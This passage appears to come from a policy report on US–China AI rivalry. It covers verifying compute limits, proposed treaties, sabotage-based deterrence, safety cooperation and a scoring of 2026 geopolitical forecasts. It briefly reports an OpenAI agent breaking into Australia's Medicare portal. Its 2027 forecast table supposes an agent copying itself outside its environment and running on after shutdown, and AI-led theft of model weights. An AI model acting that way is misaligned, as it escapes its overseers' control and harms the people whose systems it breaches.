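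Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, but about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. Checks at TSMC would also miss Huawei's processors, so Beijing would have to admit inspectors to Chinese factories. A full declaration would have to include chips that reached China in breach of American law, and Beijing is unlikely to list those without some kind of amnesty.

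**Inspections** would check how declared chips are being used. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) provides for continuous on-site monitoring, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It also allows limits on the speed of connections between chips, which would slow large training runs while leaving most inference possible. International nuclear inspectors already use similar round-the-clock surveillance.

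An inspector who can tell what a data center is computing may also learn commercial or military secrets. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman that finds arms control is rare because the openness needed to check an agreement can threaten a country's security. Technology could help by confirming that a training run was permitted without revealing its contents. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are still in research and development. They include on-chip meters, proof of what a training run did, and hardware off-switches.

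Satellite images and electricity records can reveal large hidden data centers. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building that size. One image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are less distinctive because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy, steady loads.

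The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would need to complete a banned training run. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a hard limit on the total number of operations in training: 10²⁴ in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in two. The times are based on the assumptions that each chip can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and that training uses 40% of that capacity.

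| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Appearance from outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Unusual cooling equipment | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like a hospital's | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-meter container | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

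Satellites could therefore help to police a limit of 10²⁷, since any cluster that could exceed it within a year would be very large. They would help little with a limit of 10²⁴, which 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed in a month. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. On Epoch AI's rough guess, China's stock of smuggled chips could fill more than 40 sites of the smaller size. But the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

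**Reporting by firms** would cover things outsiders can't see, such as new algorithms and the behavior of unreleased models. Its weakness, shared by the November rule on overseas data centers, is that it depends on what companies know and choose to say. Protecting whistleblowers would help, though a small secret project has few employees who could come forward.

Better algorithms make all of these methods less reliable. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, a treaty has to lower its computing limit, and smaller hidden clusters begin to matter. Some researchers therefore want to restrict AI research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including methods for finding covert projects. Monitoring scientists' ideas is much more intrusive than counting chips, and neither government has shown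 any interest in it. Controls on training also would not help with models that are already public, because, as Gomes notes, people can run them out of sight of any cloud company.

### Proposals for binding limits

MacCarthy makes one of the milder proposals, which is to review models for safety before release. A neutral body would set standards on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and auditors would certify that American and Chinese models meet them. MacCarthy suggests that Washington could enforce this by requiring cloud companies and download sites to host only certified models. An advantage is that both countries' products would be treated alike, though a determined user could still download an uncertified model from a site elsewhere.

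The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. It also requires monitoring of any group of more than about 16 H100s. A satellite might miss a site with several hundred times as many chips, so the treaty depends on nearly complete chip records from the start.

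Under "Plan A", from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would, as Gan describes it, agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. A five-year pause is far longer than the 18.9 months that Gan's main example supports. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to 31.8 months. If both countries also had to do the same safety research, and could verify it, the 18.9 months would rise to 25.5.

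The most common objection is political. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, but thought one on the most dangerous risks might be possible. Public opinion helps supporters of limits somewhat. In a poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but this has not yet led the administration to seek a slowdown.

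China has its own reason to refuse a pause, which would freeze the current ranking. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade until China agrees to a mutual limit. That threat might not work, because China answered American pressure in 2025 with pressure of its own in the rare-earth dispute. A limit that let China catch up to an agreed level would address its objection more directly, but would be hard to get through Congress.

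A third objection is that limits on computing power will eventually fail. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Supporters can fairly reply that a few years' delay would still be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control such systems, but this argument supports a temporary ban rather than a permanent one.

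If the leading country slows down alone, the effect on risk may depend heavily on the rule it adopts. In Gan's scenario, a domestic ceiling on monthly risk raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader at the most dangerous stage and lets an unrestrained rival catch up. A different domestic rule, which reserves a quarter of computing power for safety research and 5% for building stronger models, lowers the chance to 41%. These percentages follow from assumptions that Gan chose for illustration, but they suggest that a rule that looks cautious at home can be reckless once a rival is taken into account.

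Researchers also disagree about whether a race to superintelligence exists. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to get there first, and they read the loosening of American chip controls as evidence that Washington has not consistently raced either. They worry that talk of a race could start one. Roussel and colleagues note that critics of a pause often point to Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. American officials are unlikely to ignore that plan, even though it belongs to a company and is not a national program.

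### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Governments that won't sign a limit on AI might still enforce one by threatening each other. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025 under the name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country would watch the other's most advanced projects. If one came close to building superintelligence, the other would disrupt the work, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing data centers. Each country would hold back because it expected the other to respond this way.

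In the first game, sabotage lowers the reward for racing alone. Suppose successful sabotage cuts a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 1. The expected payoff from racing alone is then 4 − 3v, where v is the chance that the sabotage works, so a one-in-three chance is enough to make racing no better than restraint. This calculation leaves out what the attacker might lose by attacking.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, regard deterrence as promising because it slows both countries, whereas a race speeds both up. But they warn that any attack could lead to military escalation. They also warn that if AI companies became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only form of attack left, which would make deterrence unstable. Keeping deterrence stable therefore conflicts with protecting powerful models from criminals and spies, which requires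 better security.

The threat may not be believable either. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. They allow that if one country's systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed, the other might accept a risk of war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis. But deterrence has to work before that point, and a government would need good intelligence to know it was near. MAIM therefore still faces the verification problem, though it relies on spies rather than inspectors.

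The planned incident channel would also work less well if both governments had announced that they would secretly sabotage each other's laboratories. Every unexplained failure would look like an attack, and a message calling it an accident would be harder to believe.

### Safety research as a starting point

Several Chinese and American scholars would start with smaller steps. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls AI safety one of the few areas where the two countries can still work together. Xiao is most concerned about cyberattacks, biological misuse, and governments mistaking a malfunction for a hostile act. Xiao suggests expert dialogues, joint discussion of safety tests, and better communication about incidents.

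Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao advises against rushing into detailed military talks, because nuclear systems are too secret and the two sides trust each other too little. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The two governments could instead invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, and work together more on civilian risks.

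Some Western scholars reach similar conclusions. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing this. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, also treats the safety of frontier models as the closest parallel to the interests Washington and Moscow shared.

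Werbach also identifies the main difficulty, which is that many dangerous uses of AI are useful to armies and spies, and neither government will give up its own ability to find unknown software flaws or disrupt enemy systems. December's cryptography findings, for example, are useful for both defense and spying.

Some go further and argue that rivalry rules out cooperation. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, safety work slows progress, and states that care about relative power do as little of it as they can get away with. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Siddiqui and McGurk, 2025) reports a related worry that joint research poses unacceptable risks to national security, because it might reveal secrets or help a rival build stronger systems. For instance, a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful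 to an army.

The record so far does not fully support either side. Rivalry has not stopped researchers from working together. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of an unofficial AI dialogue since 2019, through a trade war and changes of president, and have published a shared glossary. In Beijing in 2024, Chinese and American scientists agreed on red lines for AI, including a ban on systems copying themselves without permission. But Yaqi Li, who recounts this history for China Focus, finds that the results seldom reach policymakers. Even the glossary has no channel into the work of the American standards agency. Li also doubted that any official framework would follow under Trump, which proved too pessimistic when the two governments agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue.

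The choice of topic may matter more than the general argument about cooperation. Siddiqui and McGurk conclude that verification methods and shared testing protocols suit cooperation between rivals. Two governments could, for example, develop a tamper-proof meter for AI chips without showing each other their models. Such work is also hard to do separately, because a meter is useful only if both the inspector and the inspected country trust it.

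## The forecasts for 2026 checked against events

In January 2026, experts at two American think tanks, the Atlantic Council and the Council on Foreign Relations, published forecasts about AI and geopolitics for the year. They correctly predicted that the rivalry would continue and that governments would not agree on binding limits. None of them predicted that Washington would cut off foreign access to an American model, that Trump and Xi would meet three times, or that the two governments would plan a channel for AI incidents.

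Brooking and colleagues wrote the Atlantic Council's forecasts. McGuire, Duffy and colleagues wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' forecasts, in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade* is another American outlook, written when Trump had only suggested selling advanced AI chips to China.

Institutes in Europe and China also made forecasts. MERICS (2025), a Berlin institute that studies China, polled 766 experts and observers, most of them European, in October and November 2025. Its *China in 2026* adds a forecast about rare earths. *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026), from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, ranks ten risks based on a survey and interviews with dozens of specialists. CISS published the Chinese edition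 before the May summit, though probably not as early as January.

### Fifteen forecasts scored

Few forecasters gave a probability or said what would prove them wrong. The table restates each forecast as a claim that events could contradict and gives a verdict on it as of early December.

| Forecaster | Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tess deBlanc-Knowles | Washington signs more AI partnerships and puts exports of the American AI stack at the center of its policy abroad | Partly right | Pax Silica grew to 25 signatories, but Washington also restricted chips and models for friendly countries |
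| Konstantinos Komaitis | UN members discuss AI together but adopt no binding limits on its riskiest uses | Right | They met in Geneva in July and adopted none |
| Ryan Pan | Middle powers come closer to the United States and China in AI | Untestable | Pan named no measure |
| Ryan Pan | China relies more heavily on open-source AI | Partly right | Moonshot published its best models, but Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed |
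| Mark Scott | The American, European and Chinese AI stacks grow further apart | Partly right | Beijing favored Chinese chips, but Europe still plans to use American ones |
| Chris McGuire | Pressure from both parties to reverse the chip sales grows | Right | A House committee voted 42–2 for tighter licensing, and senators of both parties attacked the sales in December |
| Chris McGuire | The sales advance China's domestic computing power by two to three years | Wrong | Nvidia seems to have delivered about a tenth of what Washington licensed |
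| Chris McGuire | Washington takes up a global nonproliferation framework for some AI capabilities | Partly right | It discussed keeping strong models from non-state actors, but only with Beijing |
| Michael Horowitz | Governments conclude no large binding agreement on AI governance | Right | No agreement sets known limits on AI |
| Michael Horowitz | The chip sales help Chinese companies compete more than they reduce investment in Chinese chips | Untestable | Too few chips arrived |
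| Kat Duffy | The EU's rules for high-risk AI take full effect in August | Wrong | The EU postponed them |
| MERICS respondents | US–China technology relations get worse | Partly right | Washington restricted rented chips, but the truce held and AI talks began |
| MERICS | Beijing uses rare-earth controls whenever others threaten its economic interests | Partly right | It squeezed Japan but kept its October 2025 notices suspended |
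| CISS | In the second half of the year, Washington moves from one-off shocks to systematic containment | Partly right | The November rule fits, but the September and November summits do not |
| Asia Society | Trump and Xi meet twice and strike no "grand bargain" | Partly right | They met three times and struck none |

Duffy's forecast was the most precise and the most clearly wrong. It relied on the date in the law as it stood in January, but that date already looked doubtful because the European Commission had proposed the delay two months earlier.

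McGuire correctly predicted the pressure but was only partly right that it would come from a consensus that the United States must stay as far ahead of China as possible. By December, much of the anger in Congress was about smuggling and Nvidia's conduct. The pressure also hadn't reversed the policy, since the January rule was still in force and it was Nvidia that had stopped selling.

Whether Horowitz's forecast about binding agreements was correct depends on what counts as "binding". The World AI Cooperation Organization is based on a treaty, but the treaty has no known limits on AI and does not include the United States. Horowitz based his forecast on the Trump administration's attitude to such agreements, so he probably meant agreements that would include the United States.

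The MERICS respondents were the most pessimistic group, with 73% expecting relations on technology to worsen and 9% expecting them to improve. Some of them may have answered before Trump and Xi settled their truce at the end of October 2025. For *Surveying the Experts*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) polled 79 American former officials and China experts that December. They split about evenly between expecting a more antagonistic relationship, a more cooperative one and no change. Their forecasts about the truce itself were more accurate. Just over half expected both sides to keep some of their commitments and fall short on others, which is roughly what happened. The suspensions held, but by Washington's account China bought fewer farm goods than it had promised.

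### What the forecasters missed

The idea of controlling AI models predates 2026. In January 2025, 13 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* gave an 89% chance that the United States would deny trained models to at least some entities before 2026, and a 10% chance of a rule covering 100 or more countries. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* lists a similar question about new controls on chips, cloud access or model weights during 2025. The consensus forecast was 55% in May and 10% in December, with three weeks remaining.

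Specialists had therefore considered both of the main American restrictions of 2026, on models and on rented chips, but the questions suggest they pictured a rule keeping technology from selected rivals. The June order covered foreigners from every country, the kind of scope the Metaculus group had thought unlikely, and led Anthropic to cut off Americans as well.

McGuire, who came closest among the January authors to anticipating the June order, wrote that the administration would have to decide whether to pursue a nonproliferation framework for "certain extremely advanced AI capabilities", and thought American dominance of AI infrastructure made one possible. Such a framework would normally commit many states to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. The June order was a letter to one company, but it had a similar aim.

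No outlook considered here predicted three summits between Trump and Xi. Asia Society expected two meetings, which would ease tensions and perhaps bring small economic deals. CISS mentioned the November gathering in Shenzhen only as something a quarrel between China and Japan might disrupt. But Shenzhen and Miami were both due to host international summits that Trump and Xi could attend, so more than two meetings were always possible.

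A bilateral incident channel was harder to foresee. The nearest January forecast came from Yan Xuetong, a professor at Tsinghua University, in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Yan, 2026), an article of January 10. Yan expected the two countries to compete for dominance in AI over the next ten years and perhaps also develop rules to contain that rivalry. The two governments agreed on the channel within nine months. In March Yan's colleague Xiao Qian did not predict a channel but gave a reason for one, arguing in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that the two countries might struggle to become partners in AI but shared a responsibility not to create a systemic risk together.

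Struct lists a prediction market on whether the Trump administration would announce an AI safety channel with China by May 22. It attracted seven traders and $72 in bets. Any formal dialogue counted as a channel, and China's Foreign Ministry announced a dialogue on May 19. But the terms required the announcement to come from the American side, and Treasury Secretary Bessent had spoken only of setting up a protocol, so the outcome was open to dispute.

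The forecasters also misjudged which government would block the chip sales. Horowitz thought the H200 would either make Chinese companies more competitive or weaken China's incentive to invest in its own chipmakers, and he thought the first more likely. Jessica Brandt, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether the extra computing power would let Beijing narrow the gap. Both assumed that China would buy the chips. But Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed to be*, a question about sales of stronger chips that resolved "no", links to reports from mid-January that Beijing had blocked the H200 itself.

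Low expectations of AI may explain several of the other misses. The Council of the EU's *Prospects for 2026* (2026), a digest of 35 outlooks from newspapers, think tanks and other organizations, reported that hype about AI seemed to have peaked and that more experts doubted whether AI companies could reach human-level AI. The June order, the incident channel and December's cryptography announcement all followed from AI becoming more capable, so a forecaster who expected it to disappoint had little reason to predict any of them.

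The exceptions support this explanation. McGuire, who expected capabilities to advance very quickly, was the one who raised nonproliferation. Duffy warned that alarming behavior by autonomous AI would not stay rare for long, and in June an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

CISS's forecast on cryptography was close, but not correct. It warned that a laboratory or technology company might suddenly announce a quantum computer able to break common encryption, exposing banks, power grids and secret communications. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December came from work with AI models, not quantum computers, and the companies say the danger is much less immediate than the one CISS described.

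### Why some forecasts could not fail

Pan wrote that the United States and China "may" retaliate further over AI supply chains because of events in Venezuela, and that Latin America "could" become their next technology battleground. The year's main disputes were over Southeast Asia, Japan and the Netherlands, but Pan's statements remain true because they claim only that these things were possible. McGuire's nonproliferation forecast is similarly hard to prove wrong, because a government that ignores a question has in a sense decided it. The table had to state McGuire's forecast and several others more firmly than the originals did.

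Other forecasts lack a clear measure. Pan's claim that middle powers would gradually close the gap could refer to models, chips, investment or use. The evidence on computing power leans against it, since even Europe's planned gigafactories would probably hold only a tiny share of the world's total. Depending on the measure, Pan might still be right about India, where American companies had pledged billions.

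The MERICS survey is also hard to check. Nearly 80% of respondents expected China to make "major" or "very major" progress in AI, and few people would now disagree, but the survey set no threshold for either term. State of AI Report, which publishes forecasts each year and grades the previous year's, made a more testable claim in 2025 when it predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts this forecast as correct because Kimi K3 took first place in a web development ranking in July 2026, although that is a narrow lead on one task.

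Some forecasts were specific but unlikely to be wrong. Komaitis predicted that UN governance of AI would be "global in form but geopolitical in substance". The slogan is a good description of the Geneva meeting, where Washington and Beijing each recommended what suited their own companies. But the UN had given neither of its AI bodies the power to make binding rules, so the prediction that they would produce none was almost certain to come true.

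Horowitz's forecast was nearly as safe. In mid-2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 19% chance that the United States and China would both join a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030. Spread evenly, that is about 4% or 5% a year, so a prediction that the two would sign no such treaty in 2026 had about a 95% chance of being right.

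Prediction markets deal with vagueness by setting terms in advance. On Manifold, where people bet play money, users bet on whether in 2026 the United States would lift its controls on current-generation AI chips for China, or major American and Chinese organizations would announce a jointly developed frontier model. Exceptions for older chips, such as the H200, did not count. Bettors put the chance of either event at about 19%, and neither had happened by early December. In another Manifold market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, bettors gave a 9% chance that China would nationalize AI research, as it does in a well-known scenario about rapid AI progress. Nothing public suggests that Beijing has done so.

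A common way to grade probability forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

19% forecast: (0.19 − 0)² = 0.036

9% forecast: (0.09 − 0)² = 0.008

50% forecast: (0.50 − 0)² = 0.25

Both markets will score well if nothing changes before the end of December, but they concern events that hardly anyone expected. A fair test of skill needs many questions, including some on which informed people disagree.

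Markets can also be badly designed. Manifold's *China’s AI chip sector make significant strides* showed a 64% chance that a prediction by the Forbes columnist Rob Toews would come true, but the market will resolve according to Toews's own verdict. Crowds are not always more accurate than experts, either. ThinkTankWeekly (2026) summarizes a RAND comparison in which a panel of experts was slightly more accurate than a crowd about China's progress in lithography.

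Many outlooks are meant to direct attention rather than predict. Adam Segal, writing with McGuire and colleagues, listed four things to watch in Chinese AI: innovation and its spread, military adoption, the position of private companies, and use abroad. Segal also urged humility about what outsiders know. A risk on such a list may also fail to occur because a government read the warning and prevented it. But a reader who wants to know which forecasters to trust next January learns little from forecasts of this kind.

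### Race or decathlon

Pan called the competition a race. Brandt thought this was probably the wrong metaphor, because a race happens once and has one winner, and the margin of victory doesn't matter. Brandt compared the rivalry to a decathlon, which requires versatility and stamina across ten events. In the AI rivalry, the events include building the best models, using AI for national security and shaping international norms.

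The comparison to a decathlon fits 2026 better because each country led in different areas. The United States led in chips and the strongest models, while China led in downloadable models and refined rare earths. Experts expect such a split to last. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, a survey of 447 specialists, found that nearly three-quarters expect the United States to be the leading military power in 2036, while 58% expect China to be the leading economic power. On technological innovation, 47% expect the United States to lead and 44% expect China to.

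The comparison with a decathlon has limits. A decathlete can't use one event to hinder a rival in another, but in 2025 China used rare earths to get an American export rule suspended. A decathlon also has an agreed table for converting results into points, while there is no agreed way to weigh a three-month lead in models against control of yttrium. And some of what the two governments discussed in 2026 was not a contest, since both sides gain if a warning about a runaway AI agent prevents a crisis.

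The rivalry would be more like a race if a lead in AI capabilities decided all the other contests. McGuire wrote of a possible "AI takeoff", in which capabilities advance so fast that they transform economies and security. A country that reached it first might use its models to design better chips, find substitutes for rare earths and break into its rival's networks. The events of 2026 don't rule this out. Whether the rivalry is more like a race or a decathlon therefore depends largely on how much a lead in AI helps a country extend that lead.

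### Forecasts for 2027

The table lists forecasts that bear on the rivalry and that events in 2027 could settle.

| Forecast | Source | Probability | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack led by AI takes a full copy of a closed frontier model's weights from a top laboratory | State of AI Report | None given | The report's 2027 edition will grade it |
| A deployed agent copies itself outside its environment and keeps operating after the original shuts down | State of AI Report | None given | Same |
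| An autonomous AI team beats human-led research on models, given equal time and compute | State of AI Report | None given | Same |
| The official US–China AI dialogue commits to a shared technical safety benchmark or evaluation framework | Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* | 25% | A joint statement by December 31, 2027 |
| China's dominance of rare earths and other critical minerals ends | Lin and colleagues | 11% of experts thought it could end within one to two years of December 2025 | China's share of refining at the end of 2027 |

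State of AI Report has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 of them, or 48%, as hits. Of the ten it made in 2025, two were hits and five were partly right. Without other evidence, a reader might give each new forecast a 20% to 48% chance of being a hit. One of its forecasts for 2027 reads "AGI 2027", which nobody can grade without a definition of artificial general intelligence.

The forecast about stolen weights matters most for American policy, because the US government could not switch off a stolen copy of a model. It is also hard to check, since a company might not notice the theft and a government might keep it secret.

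The market's 25% probability of a shared benchmark deserves little weight because almost nobody has traded in that market. Bessent's November agenda makes a shared benchmark more plausible, since it includes exchanging best practices for testing models. But the market requires a joint commitment to a specific benchmark or framework, and by early December the two governments had not even published a definition of an AI incident.

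Duffy's forecast could also still come true, because the first of the EU's postponed rules are now due to take effect in December 2027, sixteen months later than Duffy expected.
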